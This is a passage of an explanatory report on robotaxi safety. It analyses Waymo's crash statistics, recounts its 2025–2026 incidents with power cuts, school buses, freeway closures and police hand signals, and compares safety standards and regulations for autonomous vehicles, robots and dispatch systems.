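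Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, while human drivers did both equally often. But the mix doesn't show how often the cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. The data are also weak evidence about smaller companies, since Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes even under Jang's broader definition.

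### Injuries and deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on surface streets in these cities. It is based on many crashes, and the difference remains after large changes in the benchmark. Serious injuries are rarer, and the overall reduction of 95% implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Sampling error alone allows a reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also takes the severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three additional serious cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

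In three cities, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The rule of three shows how different these zeros are.

| City | Miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

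In Atlanta, the upper bound is above the human crash rate, so the count of zero is consistent with driving no better than people do. Drivers with the human crash rate would have a 15% chance of recording zero crashes over the same mileage. A company statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) was based on fewer miles. Over that distance, drivers with the human rate would average 1.2 crashes and have a 30% chance of none.

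There are even fewer data on deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving robotaxis in 2021–2024. Human drivers in their data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) A fleet as safe as those drivers would have averaged 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a 33% chance of having none.

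By June 2026, the expected number of fatal crashes at the same rough rate had grown to about six. In a one-sided test, zero or one fatal crash would then be significant evidence of a lower rate, but two would not. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a significant result, and it doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category. It also cites simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces what people would have done.

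### When the policy changes

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging policy, but Waymo's totals combine many software releases. If release i drove mᵢ miles with a crash rate of λᵢ, the total measures

Σ mᵢλᵢ / Σ mᵢ,

which can stay low after a bad update. Suppose a new release drives 16 million miles in four weeks, roughly the current pace. At Waymo's average rate it would have about 11 injury crashes, and if the update doubled the rate it would have about 21, so engineers would probably notice. The expected number of crashes with serious injuries would rise only from about 0.2 to 0.4, so the company would most likely see none in either case. If the release also caused no deaths, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 19 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's report.

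Waymo replies that researchers often pool data from different versions of a safety technology, and that it assesses every release before using it. Most of its miles are recent. The fleet drove 51 million miles between Waymo's March and June 2026 totals, about as many as in Teoh and colleagues' whole study. Results have stayed good as the software has changed, which is evidence that the company's process for approving releases works. But anyone who uses the old miles to judge the newest release has to assume that this process will catch the next serious mistake too.

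### New places and shared failures

Past miles are also weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads. Waymo's injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, so its performance has carried over well between cities. But none of these areas gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical result. A car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25, so even a lower crash rate could come with more deaths. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its benchmark comparisons when the company started there, because it had too few miles in either place.

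Failures that strike many cars at once break the assumption of independence. Suppose a fleet averages ten failures a year. If they are independent, the chance of a year without any is about one in 22,000. But if a faulty map update or a network outage disables 100 cars together once every ten years on average, about 90% of years will have no failures. A year without failures is then almost no evidence of a low failure rate, however many miles the cars drove. The strength of the evidence depends on how many map updates and network outages the fleet has experienced. After two outages without trouble, the chance of failure in the next one could still be as high as 78%, according to the exact form of the rule of three.

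A fleet can also have an excellent average while repeatedly failing in one rare situation. Smart Cities Dive reports the IIHS results alongside accounts of Waymo cars driving into flooded streets, passing stopped school buses and getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Suppose a car encounters a certain situation once every 10,000 miles and always handles it wrongly, but only one mistake in 1,000 injures anyone. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would make about 27,000 mistakes and cause about 27 injury crashes. This would raise Waymo's present rate by 0.1, to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, still 80% below the human benchmark.

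To find a weakness in a particular situation, engineers need to count encounters with that situation instead of miles. If an unchanged version of the policy handles 300 independent encounters correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 1%. Driving 300 million more miles without encountering the situation would not change the bound.

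## What happened when robotaxi fleets met conditions outside their tests?

Since the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars have had serious trouble in four situations: a power cut across San Francisco, stopped school buses, closed freeway lanes, and an intersection where an officer directed traffic by hand. All four are familiar kinds of situation, and Waymo had prepared for most of them in some form. Its cars had a rule for dark traffic lights. They slowed or stopped for school buses but then moved off too soon, and one car obeyed the officer until passing traffic hid the officer from view. Most of what outsiders know comes from Waymo's statements and the recall reports it files with NHTSA, so the causes below are largely the company's account.

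### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they sometimes also ask a remote worker to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

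The fallback ran out of capacity. If cars send λ requests an hour and staff can answer μ, then whenever λ is larger than μ,

backlog after t hours = (λ − μ)t.

In an invented example, staff can answer 600 requests an hour. They cope easily with the usual 400, but in a power cut the cars send 1,600, and the backlog grows by 1,000 an hour. After two hours, 2,000 requests are waiting, and the next car to stop will wait 3 hours and 20 minutes for an answer. If requests then fall back to 400 an hour, staff need another ten hours to clear the queue. (A real backlog stops growing once every car is waiting, which is little comfort to the traffic behind them.)

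Halting service early keeps the backlog small. If the company in the example halts service after 15 minutes and no new requests arrive, staff can clear the 250 waiting requests in 25 minutes. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

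The cars' software did generate the requests, though. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. A rule like this can pass every test on a single car and still fail in a large fleet, because the failure depends on the ratio of cars to staff. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. If a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, there would be more than four cars for each agent.

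The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Helping a car in the middle of such a jam achieves nothing until the car in front moves. He speculates that poor queue management could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. If all of these happened at dark traffic signals, the cars made one long stop for every four or five they crossed. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including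 the substation fire.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests that had stalled its cars also slowed the hotline, which firefighters needed to get stalled cars moved.

Waymo's fix gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, such a fix would have to remove at least 62.5% of the requests before staff could keep up. The fix also removes some human checks, which may have prevented a few mistakes. Waymo's announcement contains no test results. A convincing test would simulate the whole fleet with its remote staff and phone lines, because a single car at a dark signal would have passed a simulation even before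 the fix. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, calls for federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers generally have to wait. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

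According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so testing it separately from the new predictions might have found nothing wrong.

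This may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, so some may have happened before the August release.

Waymo recorded no collisions from the fault, but Austin's school district counted 19 violations in the first months of the school year. In one, a car drove past a stopped school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

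Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its chief safety officer said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. However, the school district reported five incidents in November after software updates, some of which could have involved cars that had not yet received the fix. Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day (Shepardson, 2026).

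The federal crash investigators' report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so being better than human drivers may be a low standard here.

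The November correction dealt with a prediction error and could not have prevented a wrong answer from a person. Senator Markey's office, which investigated remote assistance at seven operators, says every company claimed that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that this incident casts doubt on the claim. One possible safeguard is to require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but both would be looking at the same images and might make the same mistake. Double-checking also takes staff time. In the power-cut example, double-checking every request would halve capacity to 300 requests an hour, too few even for an ordinary day.

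Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to the local radio station Talk 1370. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete.

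Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it. For example, the event on 22 September 2025, the first listed in Waymo's own filing with NHTSA, didn't lead to a citation.

Waymo has not published how many stopped buses its cars met, though it could, and that count is needed to estimate the violation rate. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, so it has probably met a great many. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation under unchanged software would put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at 0.1%, and 30 would put it at about 10%. On present evidence, the November 2025 repair did not end the violations, though later changes may have made them much rarer.

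### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, and within a year its cars had trouble with construction and police activity. At a press event before the opening, one of the company's engineering directors had said that both can be different on freeways, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
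|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving, and in June it recalls 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software and begins to resume freeway service |
| 1 October–9 November | Cars enter closed lanes in 11 further events |
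| 6 November | A car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic in San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May events to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. These faults need different repairs, because giving closures more weight doesn't help a car that hasn't recognised a row of cones as a closure. The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

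The repair did not work well enough. California's motor-vehicle department told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). But the counts, 13 events in spring and 11 in autumn, don't show whether the cars got better at handling each closure. The cars may have met more closures after Waymo expanded its California service area in August, an expansion reported in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. They may also have run different software. The June recall covered the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

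Waymo says the 11 autumn events involved no collisions or injuries. But 11 events are too few to rule out a collision or injury rate of one in five, even if the events were independent. The same sample-size limit applies to the humanoid's 11 push-door trials. Construction zones also contain people on foot, who could be hit.

The events were probably not independent. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same closure on US 101. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same choice at the same cones, so the three entries are closer to one repeated failure than to three separate ones. Because the cars share software, an update can correct the whole fleet in days, but a bad one, like the August 2025 release, can spread a new fault just as quickly.

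Waymo could reduce the damage by closing a lane to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car has trouble there. Its June changes included better identification of planned construction zones, which helps when the road authority announces a closure in advance. But the police vehicles on 6 November were conducting a traffic break, a moving roadblock that would not appear on any map.

As of 30 November, Waymo had no software remedy for the second recall and was keeping driverless cars off freeways. This narrows the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which the cars are designed to operate. The restriction is reliable because a map shows exactly where the freeways are.

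Limits that depend on the weather are harder to enforce. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and did not come to a full stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that the company tightened its weather restrictions the same day. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

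### An intersection directed by hand

The other recall of 19 November followed a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car-news site AutoSpies, is a less authoritative source but gives the fullest description, and dates the crash to 8 May 2026. In its account, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

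The officer's instruction was still in force when the car could no longer observe it. A policy that uses only the current image cannot distinguish a hidden officer from an absent one, so the system has to remember the instruction and decide how long it applies. The car will pull out into traffic if the system forgets too soon, or stay stopped after the officer has left if it never forgets. Asking a remote worker would resolve the doubt but add another request to the queue. The published accounts don't show whether Waymo's software lost the instruction or kept it and gave more weight to the empty intersection.

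Waymo began sending out an update on hand signals at intersections in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and finished on 6 November. It is too early to judge the result, and a few weeks without incidents would mean little without a count of the intersections where officers directed the cars. The attempt to pass police on the freeway happened the day the update was completed. It suggests that obeying police in one setting may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show that the update failed, because the update dealt with intersections.

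A large power cut would test both abilities at once. In December 2025, police had to direct traffic at some intersections where the signals had failed. A car there might have to recognise a dark signal, follow an officer's directions and wait for remote help, all within a minute. Chen and colleagues found that combined disturbances do more damage than single ones, which is a good reason to test these repairs together.

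### Other fleets

All four cases involve Waymo, but this doesn't show that other operators' cars would have done better. A fleet of 3,000 cars encounters rare situations about 100 times as often as a fleet of 30 on the same roads, so a small operator can have a clean record because its cars have driven too little to encounter many of them. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Because it began so early, the investigation is little evidence of how the cars compare with Waymo's.

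Other companies also rely on remote staff. Senator Markey's office found that the delay between the car and the remote worker varied by company, and that each company decides for itself how much delay is unsafe. Any fleet that depends on remote staff can have more requests for help than they can handle. A stalled delivery robot usually blocks a pavement rather than a fire engine, but it may also have to wait for help when the staff are busy.

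### Was reinforcement learning at fault?

These cases test whole systems, and the public record rarely shows which component failed. The clearest account is of the August 2025 release, where a change in prediction interacted badly with an older feature. But Waymo didn't explain in its filing how it trained the new predictor, which could have learned from recordings without reinforcement learning. In the power cut, the known weaknesses were a confirmation rule and the number of people available to answer, and on 12 January a person made the decisive error.

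The cause of the freeway events is less clear. A policy whose training reward gave too much weight to progress or to avoiding other vehicles might well steer into a gap between cones. A hand-written list of priorities or a perception system that missed the cones could produce the same movement. To tell these explanations apart, engineers could replay the event in closed-loop simulation and replace one component at a time. If the car still enters the closure after they correct its perception of the cones, the fault lies at least partly in how it chooses its path. They would then need to know how that part was trained before they could blame reinforcement learning.

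## What do laws and standards require developers to show?

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the government intervenes if problems arise. No federal official had to approve the software that drove Waymo's cars past school buses and into closed lanes. In the European Union, a manufacturer must get approval from an authority first. Regulators in many countries also increasingly expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

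### How a safety case works

A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and gives evidence for each. Suppose a driverless shuttle runs on one five-kilometre route at up to 30 kilometres per hour, in daylight and never on ice. These limits are its operational design domain. Its makers claim that within these limits it stops in time for a pedestrian who steps out at least 15 metres ahead.

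| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle starts braking within 0.5 seconds | 3,000 independent encounters with the current software, none with late braking |
| It slows by at least 5 metres per second squared on a wet road | Repeated track tests with a full load and worn tyres |
| It never runs on ice | Tests of the road-temperature sensor and the automatic shutdown |

The argument is that the shuttle travels 4.2 metres in the half second it takes to react and another 6.9 metres while braking, so it stops in 11.1 metres. If it took a full second to react, it would need 15.3 metres and the claim would fail. On ice, braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would need 21.5 metres even with a half-second reaction, so the case depends on the shutdown working.

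This layout helps a reviewer find weak points. By the rule of three, the late-braking rate could still be as high as 0.1% after the 3,000 encounters, so the evidence doesn't support a claim that the shuttle always stops in time. The reviewer might also ask how many of the pedestrians were children, or whether any encounters took place in low sun.

### What three standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, centres on the safety case. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco power cut, helped write it. The standard lists topics and common mistakes that the case has to address. It calls for an independent assessment and for measurements that show whether each claim remains true in service, such as a running count of the shuttle's late stops. It doesn't set a limit on how many late stops are acceptable.

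ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a working camera can miss a pedestrian against a low sun, and a learned policy can misjudge an unfamiliar junction. Developers have to reduce known hazards, by redesigning the system or narrowing its operational design domain, and search for unknown ones. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk and justify how much testing is enough.

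ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate automated driving with scenarios, but it sets no general pass mark. It groups the causes of danger into perception, traffic and vehicle control, so glare, a car cutting in and a gust of wind would fall into different groups. Engineers work out which combinations of these causes are reasonably foreseeable, then test whether the system avoids the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

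None of the three standards therefore sets a numerical limit on crashes for all developers, and two companies could follow all three and still accept quite different levels of risk. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### Approval first, or recall afterwards

| Place | What has to happen before driverless service | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards | No federal test of driving competence |
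| California | State agencies issue permits | Permit system in force, with Waymo barred from freeways since November |
| European Union | A national authority approves the vehicle type | EU rules of 2022 in force, UN regulation adopted |
| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle | Law passed in 2024, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | National and local authorities permit pilots and services | Mandatory national standards in preparation |

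US federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection. A robotaxi can meet all of them without anyone testing whether it waits for a school bus. If a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. This system lets companies improve their software quickly, but some defects are discovered only after they have endangered someone.

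NHTSA wants to add tests of driving behaviour. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would first ask the public and industry which "behavioral competencies" automated vehicles need. NHTSA hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) lists a proposal on lighting for automated vehicles and a December workshop on automated driving, but no proposed driving test.

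Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute devoted to autonomous-vehicle safety, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The draft includes safety cases. A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11, and Congress Docket lists no later step. Regulation is more complicated for driverless lorries because one agency regulates how commercial vehicles operate and another regulates their design (Holland & Knight, 2026).

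California does require a company to get a permit from the motor-vehicle department before it deploys driverless cars, and another from the utilities commission before it carries paying passengers. But the application relies heavily on the company's own tests and its certification that the cars are safe within their operational design domain. The department can act faster than a recall by restricting a permit, as it did on freeways in November.

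The EU rules of 2022, written for vehicles built in small series, require an approval authority to examine the manufacturer's safety management and test evidence. They also give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Showing by mileage alone that vehicles meet the limit would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. That is nearly three times Waymo's total by June 2026, so an authority that uses this limit has to rely on other evidence too. National law still largely determines where approved vehicles may operate.

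Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles under which authorised vehicles drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives.

China's standards will cover Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within their operational design domain. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will build on the new UN rules and add more detailed technical requirements.

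### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving because its members belong to two different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, used by the EU, the UK and Japan, authorities approve vehicle types. The new regulation under this treaty, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The EU can bring such regulations into its own approval system (European Commission, 2025).

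The other set is a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States and China. It doesn't bind American manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of such a regulation into its national rules. A country that decides it can't has to explain why in writing.

Sources give different starting dates for the rules. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they were expected to enter into force in about a month, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation 185, because a new regulation under the 1958 Agreement normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies member countries. If that date is right, the regulation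 was not yet in force in December 2026.

Under both sets of rules, manufacturers need audited safety management, credible simulation, track and road tests, a safety case, and monitoring after release. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on these than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). How demanding the rules are will therefore depend partly on how authorities interpret them. A guidance document on suitable evidence was still being prepared for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

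### Robots

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 applies to most robots until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, control systems must withstand foreseeable outside influences, and a robot with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. In their risk assessments, manufacturers must also consider how that behaviour might change after the robot goes on sale.

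An outside body must assess some machines whose safety functions use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. This requirement may not apply to a walking policy that stays fixed after training, especially if a separate conventional system performs the safety functions. The regulation does not list any pushes, slopes or sensor errors that a robot must withstand.

Robot standards set numerical requirements for the protective system around the policy, which works much like a runtime filter. ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and was revised in 2025, includes force and pressure limits for contact with people. It also requires safety functions, such as a protective stop, to meet reliability levels. One commonly used level permits fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. These requirements don't measure how well the policy does its task, so a robot arm could meet them all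 and still drop half the objects it picks up.

A protective stop works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, but it too has no general robustness test for learned policies.

### Dispatch

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The high-risk list includes systems that allocate work based on a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics. This probably covers a dispatch system that learns which couriers tend to accept long trips, but probably not one that uses only location, time and expected fares. Meituan's dispatch system estimates couriers' route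 preferences, so a similar system in the EU might well be covered.

The developer of a qualifying system must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The Act sets no values for these, and developers of work-allocation systems assess their own compliance. It is also unclear whether a surge in requests after a concert counts as an error, a fault or an inconsistency, since the requests are genuine and the software may be working as designed.

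None of this is binding yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as work allocation, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars' driving systems, which the Act leaves to vehicle legislation.

Member states had to put the Platform Work Directive into national law sooner, by 2 December 2026. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems affect them and must evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can ask for a review of important decisions. Platforms must also assess risks to employees' health and safety, including whether the systems put undue pressure on them.

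The directive requires transparency and human review but no robustness test, so a platform could meet these requirements even if its matching system left half a city without drivers on New Year's Eve.

### Safety cases, fixed tests or outside audits?

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed list of tests can cover every road, vehicle and design. A lorry on a motorway and a shuttle on a campus need different evidence, and developers can update a safety case as they discover new hazards. If developers know the exact scenarios in a fixed test, they can also train a learned policy on them, and a high score may then be weak evidence of how the policy performs in other situations.

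Morrison wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, also wants measurable requirements, although it supported adopting the UN rules. It objects that the draft requires driving at the level of a "competent and careful human driver" without defining that level. It also argues that judging a company's internal processes sets no minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers' judgements are subjective.

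The carmakers reasonably object to another sentence in the draft, which says that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Testing can't prove that a system will never cause a collision. They would rather require the absence of unreasonable risk, but that wording gives no figure for how much risk is unreasonable.

A human benchmark can be measurable for a narrow task. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, includes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk when a car cuts in, takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts and by at least 6.6 metres more before the speeds match. The model driver could therefore avoid a car that cuts in 25 metres ahead, but not one that cuts in 10 metres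 ahead. Nobody has an equally simple formula for how a human driver would handle an intersection where a police officer is partly hidden from view.

A fixed test can miss failures if it is poorly designed. For example, Waymo's cars often stopped for school buses and then drove on, so they would have passed a test that ended when the car stopped.

Safety advocates put more weight on outside scrutiny. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objects that the draft SELF DRIVE Act wouldn't require companies to routinely send their safety cases to the government. In *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce* (2026), Brooks adds that the bill would allow commercial deployment without even a minimal federal safety evaluation and would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already does.

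The carmakers doubt that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess these systems in every complex situation. That is a reason to limit the conclusions drawn from an audit, but not to skip the audit. An auditor can ask how many school buses the cars encountered, or whether anyone tested a new predictor together with an older feature, without understanding every weight in a neural network.

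Reporting rules affect how much an auditor can learn. The carmakers object that the UN draft would count any injury that needs medical attention, perhaps even one treated with a bandage from a pharmacy. They also point out that minor sensor damage can leave a car needing a tow. Both categories would include trivial events, but common events reveal a change in performance much sooner than deaths do. Regulators could collect them all and analyse the serious ones separately.

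Frequent software updates are a reason to use both scenario tests and a safety case. A developer can run a large set of fixed scenarios on every release, and the regulator can keep some of them secret so that nobody can train on them. An independent auditor could then review only the parts of the safety case that the update affects, instead of reviewing the whole case each time.
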